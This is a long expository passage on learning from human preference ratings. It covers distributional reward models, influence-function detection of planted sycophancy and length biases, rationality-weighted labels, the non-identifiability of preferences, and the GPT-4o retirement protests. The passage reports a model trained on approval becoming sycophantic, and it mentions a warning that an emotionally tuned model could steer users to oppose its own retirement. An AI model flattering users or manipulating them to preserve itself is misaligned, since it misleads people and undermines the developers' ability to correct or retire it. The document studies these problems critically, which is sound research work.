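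Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% lose 20 points when it doesn't. On average, users lose 0.8 points if the chatbot mentions the grant and 4 points if it doesn't, but they vote 80/20 for leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer would win against the alternatives. The Borda count doesn't depend on how much the outcome matters to each voter. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

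Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the model learns an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, for each answer:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose answer A has an average of 0.3 and a spread of 2.0, while B has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5. A wins about 56% of the votes, and a developer who looked only at averages would choose it. But the lowest 1% of ratings fall below −4.4 for A and below −1.2 for B. A cautious developer could choose B, because A is much more likely to be very bad for someone.

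Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on hh-rlhf, in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that used average scores did worse, at 32.1%. When the researchers compared that model's low scores instead, the rate fell to 13.4%. With this change, it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Recording the spread of scores helped only with a suitable rule for using it. The experiment mixed two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, so it is indirect evidence about protecting minorities.

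Choosing by the lowest scores gives the most dissatisfied people something close to a veto. That would help the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The spread is also hard to estimate, because doubling every average and every spread would leave the predicted votes unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by adding coarse labels of how good each answer is.

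Other methods train several reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a small set of models whose combined choices reproduce the observed vote. For the ten raters, four models could prefer informal drafts and one could prefer formal drafts, which would preserve the 80/20 split. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes learning a few reward functions shared by all raters and a separate set of weights for each rater. These personal models can serve as members of a jury.

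These methods need to know which ratings came from the same person, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this information is often missing. The developer must also decide how to handle differences between raters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes presenting a range of views, adapting to each user, and giving each answer as often as a population would, and argues that any such aim must specify whose preferences count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method can model diverse preferences carefully and still discard them by selecting one answer at the end.

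A model that preserves minority views will also preserve errors. A careless rater gets a personal reward model too, and a rater who always picks flattery gets one that rewards flattery. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to check that a preference exists before modelling it. Asking raters the same question more than once can help separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency. If different people's scores for an answer have a variance of 400, and one person's repeated scores for it typically have a variance of 100, then about 300 comes from lasting differences. Those will include differences in taste and in how people understand the question. They would also include a stable liking for flattery, and whether to override that is a separate question from whether the rater is reliable.

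## Finding biased comparisons one at a time

Dropping or discounting raters treats all of a person's ratings alike, even though reliable raters sometimes pick an answer for a bad reason and unreliable ones still get many comparisons right. Researchers have therefore also tried judging each comparison separately. One method estimates whether a label improves or worsens the reward model's performance on a small set of comparisons that the developer trusts. Another uses a judge model to assess whether a choice looks like the result of a cognitive bias. Both can find biased labels, but only after someone has decided what an unbiased choice would be. A proof published in 2018 shows why this can't be determined from the raters' choices alone.

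### How much one label matters

The obvious way to measure a label's effect is to remove it, retrain the reward model and see whether the model does better on the trusted set. For 15,000 labels, that would mean training 15,000 models. An influence function, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimates the answer without retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to preference data:

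influence of label i = −g_Tᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the label's loss, which records how that loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly, and g_T is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves, and its inverse H⁻¹ converts a push on the parameters into the distance they would move. If the resulting number is positive, giving the label more weight would raise the loss on the trusted set, so the label is harmful. Dividing the number by the count of training labels gives roughly how much the trusted-set loss would fall if the developer removed the label.

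This is easy to check with a reward model whose only parameter is a bonus for the longer answer. Suppose 60 of 100 labels favour the longer answer. The best bonus is then ln(60/40), or 0.41. Longer and shorter answers win equally often in the trusted set, so a smaller bonus would fit it better. The gradient of the loss is −0.4 for a label that favours the longer answer and 0.6 for one that favours the shorter, so its average over the trusted set is 0.1. H is 0.24. A label that favours the longer answer has an influence of −(0.1 × −0.4) / 0.24, or 0.17, so removing one should reduce the average trusted loss by 0.17/100, or 0.0017. Refitting the model without that label reduces it by 0.0016.

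In this example, all 60 votes for the longer answer get the same score, including any where the longer answer was better. A full-sized reward model can distinguish some of these votes from each other because it learns about much more than length.

But H is so large that the calculation takes a lot of computing power. Min and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 in which training adjusted 42 million parameters, so H would have 42 million rows and columns. They used an approximation called DataInf, which treats H as an average of simple matrices, one per label, and averages their inverses instead of inverting their average. A short formula inverts each simple matrix, and the whole calculation then needs only dot products, found by multiplying two gradients number by number and adding up the results.

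The gradients for 100,000 comparisons would still fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient by shuffling its numbers, reversing the signs of a random half or so, and summing the numbers in 65,536 groups. Using the same shuffle and signs for every gradient roughly preserves the dot products. The compression cut storage to 24 gigabytes and running time from 28.8 hours to about 11.

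### Planted labels and real ones

To test the method, Min and colleagues planted biased labels in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset. In one set of 15,000 comparisons, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic answer, as scored by two language models. Their trusted sets came from comparisons held back from training. One had 2,629 comparisons in which raters had preferred the shorter answer, and the other had 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic one.

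The table gives the probability that each detector ranks a randomly chosen reversed label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unreversed one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's lack of confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the trusted set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |

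The last two are outlier detectors, which look for comparisons that produce unusual activity inside the reward model. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions found 5.3 percentage points more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o did, and 14.8 points more of the sycophancy-biased labels.

A filter based on these scores would still remove far more ordinary labels than planted ones. To catch 80% of the reversed length labels, a developer would also have to flag 34% of the rest. In a set of 15,000, that means flagging about 790 reversed labels and 4,700 others, so only one flagged label in seven would be planted. For sycophancy, it would be about one in 16.

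Some of those other labels were also suspect, because the original raters had their own biases. Min and colleagues therefore ran the method on hh-rlhf without reversing any labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 comparisons whose labels had the worst influence scores and 100 chosen at random, without seeing the original labels. For length bias, they disagreed with 47 of the worst-scoring labels and 13 of the random ones. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55 and 33, respectively.

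The labels the method picks out are doubtful more often than randomly chosen ones, especially for length. But the new annotators agreed with the original rater on 38 of the 100 worst length labels, so deleting all 100 would have removed many sound judgements. The 33 disagreements in the random sycophancy sample suggest that many of these pairs were close calls, where a second annotator's label isn't a reliable correction.

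### What the trusted set decides

When Min and colleagues replaced the trusted set with comparisons in which the longer answer had won, the detector's score for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202. It now ranked the planted labels among the most helpful, because a label's influence is measured against the trusted set. In the one-parameter model, if the longer answer wins 80% of the trusted comparisons, a vote for the longer answer has an influence of −0.33 instead of 0.17, even though the label and the reward model are the same.

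The trusted set must also resemble the training data. A trusted set drawn from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts and answers from a newer model, gave a score of 0.620. The set doesn't have to be large, since about 50 comparisons were enough for length bias and 100 for sycophancy.

Min and colleagues then corrected the data by reversing the labels with the worst scores. Reversing 9.84% of the length labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 50% to 64% where the shorter answer should win, but lowered it from 45% to 38% where the longer one should. The gain is unsurprising, because they used the same trusted set to choose the labels and to measure the improvement. Across both kinds of comparison, accuracy rose from 47% to 49%. A model trained on the original labels also scored 49%, and guessing would score 50%, so the result is a poor guide to what correction would do for a competent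 reward model. The sycophancy results are more encouraging, with overall accuracy rising from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels, but this was measured on only 321 comparisons.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried the method on about 8,500 pairs of summaries without planting any bias. Their trusted set was 100 comparisons chosen at random from the held-back data. Removing the worst 10% of the training labels improved accuracy by at most 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. They had left out the source texts to save computation, so the reward model couldn't check the summaries against them. A random trusted set also can't expose a bias that the raters share, because its own ratings contain the same bias.

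*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts the method to DPO. Influence scores might also help raters improve. Min and colleagues simulated a novice who gave the wrong weight to qualities such as correctness and verbosity, then used an expert's trusted labels to adjust those weights, which raised the novice's agreement with the expert by 15.8%. A real novice would have to work out from examples what to change.

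### Treating a suspect choice as nearly random

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a judge model to assess individual choices, whereas Williams and colleagues used one to reject whole conversations. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with one more parameter:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r_A − r_B))

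Here β is the rater's assumed rationality, not the optimisation pressure that it stood for in Shapira and colleagues' formulas. At β = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and at β = 0 the rater tosses a coin. Developers normally use the same β for every label. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each, based on the judge's estimate, D, of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias:

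β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls near θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Horter and colleagues used steeper settings in their experiments. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, β falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the formula comes close to keeping or ignoring each label outright.

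D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. A well-known test describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A rater who picks the first has given an especially useful label. Horter and colleagues' trained model answered 9.4% of test questions correctly when they based β only on whether the question invited bias, and 54.6% when they based it on the chosen answer.

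They used two datasets of such questions. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. They left out stereotyping, one of the biases in CogBias. They reduced each item to a choice between the correct answer and the one the bias would suggest. The researchers simulated all the ratings, giving each question three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

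ChatGPT 5.2 judged the BRU choices, and a small Mistral model judged CogBias. The Mistral model consistently scored some biases backwards, so the researchers used 20 examples of each bias to find these biases and reverse the model's scores for them. With this correction, the model identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs.

The table shows how often models trained on CogBias gave the correct answer. The model scored 42.4% before this training.

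| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, with three biased labels for each correct one, the method scored 49.2% and the fixed settings scored about 10%. The model's score on the TruthfulQA quiz didn't change significantly after training on CogBias.

The gains depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. Compared with a fixed β, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which the judge did little better than chance. A judge that can tell which answer is biased can usually tell which one is correct, so a developer could also ignore the raters and train on the judge's choices. Horter and colleagues didn't compare their method with that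 simpler option.

### A low β is not a small weight

Horter and colleagues describe a low β as a way of giving a label less weight. That is accurate early in training, but not always later. For a label whose chosen answer leads by a reward gap of Δ, the strength with which training pushes the gap wider is:

with adjusted rationality: β × (1 − sigmoid(β × Δ))

with a weighted loss: w × (1 − sigmoid(Δ))

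The second line shows the effect of leaving the formula alone and multiplying the label's loss by a weight, w. When the gap is zero, a β of 0.05 and a weight of 0.05 both reduce the label's push to one-twentieth of an ordinary label's. When the gap reaches 3, the weighted label's push has fallen to 0.002, while the low-β label's is still 0.023, about ten times stronger. With such a low β, the formula predicts that only 54% of raters would choose the winning answer at a gap of 3, so training keeps widening the gap to fit the rater's choice.

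Suppose both answers to a question flatter the user, the judge suspects every choice between them, and 75% of raters pick answer A. The gap that best fits the votes is the log odds divided by β:

best gap = ln(0.75 / 0.25) / β

The reward gap is 1.1 at β = 1 but 22 at β = 0.05. Given enough training, the labels that the developer trusts least would therefore produce the largest difference in reward, and the policy would learn to seek that reward. With a weighted loss, the gap stays at 1.1 whatever the weight.

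This follows because a low β means that raters choose almost at random. If 75% of them still agree, the difference between the answers must be very large. But biased raters make predictable errors. People who fall for the Linda question all give the same wrong answer, and a low β can't represent that pattern.

The experiments avoided this problem because every question had one label for the correct answer, and the judge usually trusted that label. If it has a β of 0.95 and the three biased labels have 0.05, the correct answer leads by 2.5 at the best fit. It would lead by 1.8 if the same values were used as weights, and trail by 1.1 with no adjustment. Horter and colleagues also tried applying a single β of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to every label. Under the formula, this fails because a shared β stretches all the best-fitting gaps equally, so the losing answer still trails.

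In practice, training would probably stop long before a gap reached 22, and trusted labels on similar questions would limit the gap. The danger is greatest with long training and on subjects where the judge rates nearly every choice as untrustworthy. A developer who wants to ignore suspect labels can avoid this danger by weighting the loss.

### One choice, two explanations

A developer who knew the size of a bias could subtract it, as style control does for length. Suppose a flattering review of a business plan beats a frank one in 73% of votes, so the log odds are 1.0. The vote reflects the raters' preference plus any bias:

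log odds of choosing the flattering review = preference + bias

Raters may want encouragement, in which case the preference is 1.0 and the bias is zero. Or they may want a frank opinion but flattery biases their judgement, in which case the preference is −0.5 and the bias is 1.5. Both pairs add up to 1.0, so both predict a 73% vote. Collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of the total, but wouldn't show how much of it is preference and how much is bias.

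Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone can't reveal what they want. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

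In their poker example, Alice has a full house that only one possible hand could beat, and she calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites for this hand, but either would lead her to call.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would express the explanation, and some absurd explanations are very short. For example, a person might want nothing and act by fixed rules, or want to do exactly what they do and be perfectly rational about it. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version that fits the same behaviour, in which the person wants the opposite of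 what we would suppose and always plans for the worst result. The reversed version is no more complex, because a program that looks for the lowest score is no longer than one that looks for the highest.

They also conjecture that a sensible explanation would be longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A critic could reply that people's real goals and errors may be the shortest explanation of their behaviour, since they produce it. Even if that is right, the mirror image of that explanation would be about as short.

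Economists also face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economics and machine learning infer what people want from what they do, and describe this as a basic problem in both fields.

Experimenting on people can sometimes reveal more than watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a simulated user who learns which options work by trying them. If an option works half the time and the user mistakes one failure in five for a success, the option will seem to work 60% of the time. The user then acts exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works 60% of the time, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two.

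Confirmation bias is easier to expose, because it makes people discount failures of an option they already believe in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. The test can miss a fixed bias like the one-in-five error. It also requires deliberately giving people bad results, and it works only because the observer knows the results were bad and assumes a particular account of how people learn.

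### Assuming that people are partly rational

People guess each other's preferences every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions. A follow-up post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, describes attributing preferences to someone as a stance an observer takes in order to satisfy those preferences, rather than to predict behaviour.

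One such assumption is that people are usually close to rational. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested it on simulated agents that moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some were overconfident, some short-sighted, and some gave in to small rewards along the way. A program observed their behaviour and tried to work out both what they wanted and how they planned. The researchers then measured how much reward a perfect planner would earn by following the program's conclusions:

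| What the program started with | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| No assumption about rationality | 3% |
| Agents are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Agents are rational apart from random errors | 80% |
| Agents are close to rational, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| 7,000 examples in which the agents' goals were known | 90% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming there were none, but the program performed very poorly without a starting assumption. The neural network that learned the biases also introduced errors. For perfectly rational agents, an exact method that assumed near-rational planning earned 98%, while the two learning methods earned 87% to 89%.

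*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If an observer knows only that an agent is learning to act well, the agent's behaviour reveals its favourite action in each situation but not, in general, how it ranks the others. Recovering the full ranking takes a stronger assumption, such as that the agent chooses better actions more often, following a specific mathematical rule.

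Assuming that raters are partly rational rules out the possibility that they consistently choose the answers they like least, but it is consistent with both explanations of the business-plan vote. Someone who wants encouragement and picks the encouraging review is perfectly rational, so a developer who always preferred the most rational explanation would never find any bias towards flattery.

If the developer knows what the bias is, biased choices can be unusually informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone deciding whether to walk past a hole to reach a reward. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so the observer can tell which one it is. Similarly, if flattery is known to add 1.5 to the log odds, a vote for the frank review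 is stronger evidence for frankness than it would otherwise be. Giving every suspect label a low β or a small weight ignores this knowledge.

### Where the standard comes from

Both methods for finding biased comparisons depend on a standard from outside the ratings being checked. For influence functions, the standard comes from the trusted set. For Horter and colleagues' method, it comes partly from the judge's training and partly from examples with known answers, which the researchers used to calibrate the judge and choose k and θ.

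Some subjects have a standard that nearly everyone accepts. The laws of probability settle the Linda question, a reference book settles the capital of Australia, and a list of features settles whether a television has 8K resolution. Rawat and Rust mention chess, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If a player is trying to win, a losing move is a mistake rather than an unusual preference.

Rules about sensible decisions are less certain. BRU includes the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of the money or effort already spent on it. A person who finishes a dull course because they paid for it commits the fallacy if only future benefits matter to them, but they may also value finishing what they start. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle. Some changed their minds after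 hearing an argument for the other side.

Neither the right warmth for a condolence note nor the right amount of praise for a beginner's poem can be looked up in a reference book, so a trusted set for these would record its compiler's taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. That defence is reasonable for questions like Linda's, but it wouldn't cover a judge that treated warmth as a symptom of bias.

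For matters of taste, the developer could build the trusted set by giving some raters more time and information and asking them to compare the answers again. If 50 to 100 comparisons are enough, as in Min and colleagues' experiments, this would be affordable. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions. The developer would therefore need consistency checks like those Ghafouri and colleagues propose.

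## The withdrawal of GPT-4o: when correction overrides what users want

Users rarely find out that a developer has discarded their ratings, because they never use the assistant that those ratings would have produced. GPT-4o was an exception. OpenAI released a model trained partly on users' choices, and some users became deeply attached to it. The company withdrew it in August 2025, restored it for paying customers, and withdrew it again in February 2026. The protests show what people say when a company replaces a model they like with one that flatters them less.

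### Two withdrawals

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in its place and removed GPT-4o for most users. Wu recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) that OpenAI had the old model write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again.

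In late September, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who relied on GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they most wanted it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on more widely used models. OpenAI explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

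The 0.1% figure may understate demand. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that only paid subscribers had the menu for choosing a model. If OpenAI counted all users, and one in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT also had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so if half used it on a given day, even 0.1% would be 400,000 people.

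Software developers could still build products on GPT-4o. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a trade blog post, says this access will end on 14 January 2027.

OpenAI didn't mention flattery or harm in its announcement, so it didn't present the retirement as a correction. But it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and had listed reduced unhealthy emotional reliance as one of the model's improvements over GPT-4o. Wu also quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Whatever the motive, people who liked GPT-4o's manner could no longer have it, and the company chose the replacement.

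### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work; both figures include the 6% that did both. One user called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A third credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression.

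Some users objected to losing the choice itself. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. The sample is small, and people who write "forced" may be more inclined to write about rights anyway. Still, Lai found no similar pattern for the language of grief and attachment, which suggests that the way OpenAI made the change provoked a separate complaint.

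Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a small OpenAI model to classify 61,846 posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could be counted under two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. About 13% objected to how others portrayed the protesters, for instance as addicted or delusional.

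Neither study shows how many ChatGPT users agreed. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. People who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu has also only begun to check the automatic classification against human judgement.

Some of the anger may have been about change rather than about GPT-4o. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, its fans complained that the replacement was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). But the campaign for GPT-4o has lasted unusually long. In October 2026, eight months after the retirement, the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) found supporters still posting and asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run it.

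### Why a developer should listen

Users know things about their lives that OpenAI can't see. A transcript may show GPT-4o praising a writer's outline, but not whether the praise helped the writer finish the book. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgements for theirs risks disempowering them, even if those judgements are meant to help. The same objection applies to a developer who decides which of users' ratings reflect what those users really value.

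People can also enjoy flattery knowingly. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, quotes someone who said of AI, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits." By the second withdrawal, the press had been describing GPT-4o as sycophantic for months, and many protesters probably knew this. Wu's categories don't separate them from the rest, so nobody knows how many did. Those who did resemble someone who hires a relentlessly cheerful fitness instructor but doesn't take the praise at face value.

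OpenAI also has business reasons both to keep a popular model and to retire it. A model that people love brings them back every day, but maintaining an old model takes staff and computing power away from new ones. OpenAI could justify either decision by appealing to what users would want on reflection, and users can't easily check whether that was the real reason.

### Why a developer might overrule them

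Users' preference for a product should count for less if the product created that preference by manipulating them. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-4o for winning users' approval, so that approval is weak evidence that the model was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern.

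That argument needs independent evidence of manipulation. If protesting counts as a symptom of manipulation, nothing satisfied users say could count in the model's favour. Outside influence also doesn't always discredit a preference. For example, a friend's enthusiasm may give someone a lasting love of opera. Influence is more suspect when it works only because the person doesn't notice it, as when a shopper buys a laptop for a feature that a chatbot invented.

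People may also regret what they approved of, as some Claude users regretted sending messages it had drafted. A response that satisfies the user can also harm someone who never used the product. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a quarrel after a chatbot had taken their side.

A developer could resolve some of the disagreement by deciding separately which chatbots people may use and how their ratings affect training. Someone who likes being flattered has a strong claim to use a flattering chatbot themselves, but a weaker claim to make the default assistant flatter everyone else, which their thumbs-up may do once it enters the training data. A developer could keep such a chatbot available and still discount its users' ratings when training the default model. This wouldn't protect users whom the flattering chatbot harms.

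### True preferences and good assistants

The economist John Harsanyi's distinction between manifest and true preferences supports discounting biased ratings. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he described manifest preferences as those a person shows through their behaviour, and true preferences as those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. True preferences are close to what developers mean by reflective preferences. If a user gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan with a fatal flaw, a developer who discards the rating can say that the user would have wanted to hear about the flaw.

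But a person may never have had their true preference. If satisfying preferences is what makes someone's life better, as Harsanyi's approach assumes, it is unclear why a hypothetical preference should outrank an actual one. A defender could reply that information and careful thought are valuable in themselves, but then the theory relies on something besides preferences.

Knowing the facts may not be enough to change what people want either. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi discusses informed preferences about drug addiction. An addict can know everything about a drug and still want it. Similarly, a participant in Kirk and colleagues' experiment who wanted a chatbot more while liking it less might still have wanted it after reading about that pattern.

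Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences should be the final target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, which a single reward score can't fully represent. Raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, such as whether it follows instructions, rather than whether the assistant is good for them over months of use. Training on such ratings can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can readily weigh time against comfort. For a general assistant, Tan and colleagues would use informed preferences where possible, and otherwise a standard of what a good assistant does, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it.

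Under that approach, OpenAI would ask whether a good assistant would flatter a user, and wouldn't need to know whether the user truly wanted it. Similarly, a doctor doesn't prescribe antibiotics just because a patient wants them. But people disagree about what makes a good assistant, as they do about what makes a good answer. The user who missed Rui wanted a companion, and might reject a standard written for assistants. Tan and colleagues allow for different standards for different AI systems, so a companion could have its own. But whoever wrote that standard would hold much of the power that a developer has when filtering ratings.

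For now the companies write the standards, and both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution rule out flattery. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec calls for giving people as much freedom to use and customise the assistant as is safe, but discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. The constitution allows reliance if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn programming. The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and usually to favour the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user.

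Both documents allow GPT-4o's warmth but not its flattery. They are less clear about the user who credited GPT-4o with relieving their depression. That user emphatically endorsed their reliance on the model, but the constitution's test would be whether they would still endorse it on reflection.

### How many harmless conversations a filter would catch

A developer with a sound reason to overrule some users still has to identify them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is severely harmful, and a filter correctly classifies 95% of harmful conversations and 95% of harmless ones. In 1,000 conversations, it will probably catch the harmful one, but it will also flag about 50 of the 999 harmless ones. Only about one in 51 flagged conversations is therefore harmful.

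Confining the filter to high-risk topics improves these odds, because true cases are more common there. The 8% rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations about relationships and lifestyle is between four and nine times the rate for all conversations, depending on how much the categories overlap. The second row of this table assumes that severe harm is five times as common in relationship conversations as elsewhere:

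| What the filter looks for | True cases per 1,000 | Conversations flagged | True cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm in all conversations | 1 | 51 | 1 (2%) |
| Severe harm in relationship conversations | 5 | 55 | 5 (9%) |
| Moderate or severe potential in relationship conversations | 80 | 122 | 76 (62%) |

The third row looks much better, but mainly because it includes milder cases, many of which may do no harm. If the developer wants to remove only severe harm, more than 90% of the flagged relationship conversations are still false alarms. A filter limited to relationships would also miss false beliefs about medicine.

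A second check could help. If another judge, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, reviewed the 51 conversations from the first row, about three would remain flagged, and roughly a quarter of those would be true cases. Two similar language models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

An accuracy of 95% may also be optimistic. In Sharma and colleagues' validation, which used 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating as a human 74% of the time. The researchers deliberately included extra severe cases, so this figure doesn't measure the false-alarm rate in ordinary use.

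Losing 5% of harmless ratings would matter little to training if the losses were random, but a judge is likely to make more mistakes about people who use the assistant in unusual ways. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the classifier meant to detect users who treated Claude as their master also flagged some who had Claude call them "Master". Suppose 1% of harmless conversations come from people with uncommon religious beliefs, and the filter wrongly flags half of these but only 4.5% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is still about 5%, but it discards half of that group's ratings. The average doesn't show this loss, which is also a problem with filters that drop minority raters.

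A filter's mistakes do more harm when it acts during the conversation, as OpenAI's switching between models did. With 100 million conversations a day, a filter with these error rates would interrupt about five million harmless ones to catch 95,000 harmful ones. When filtering training data, the developer can review a flagged conversation before deciding what to do with its rating. A flag raises the chance that a conversation is severely harmful from 0.1% to only about 2%, so reviewing it makes more sense than deleting the rating outright.

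### Telling a distorted preference from a real one

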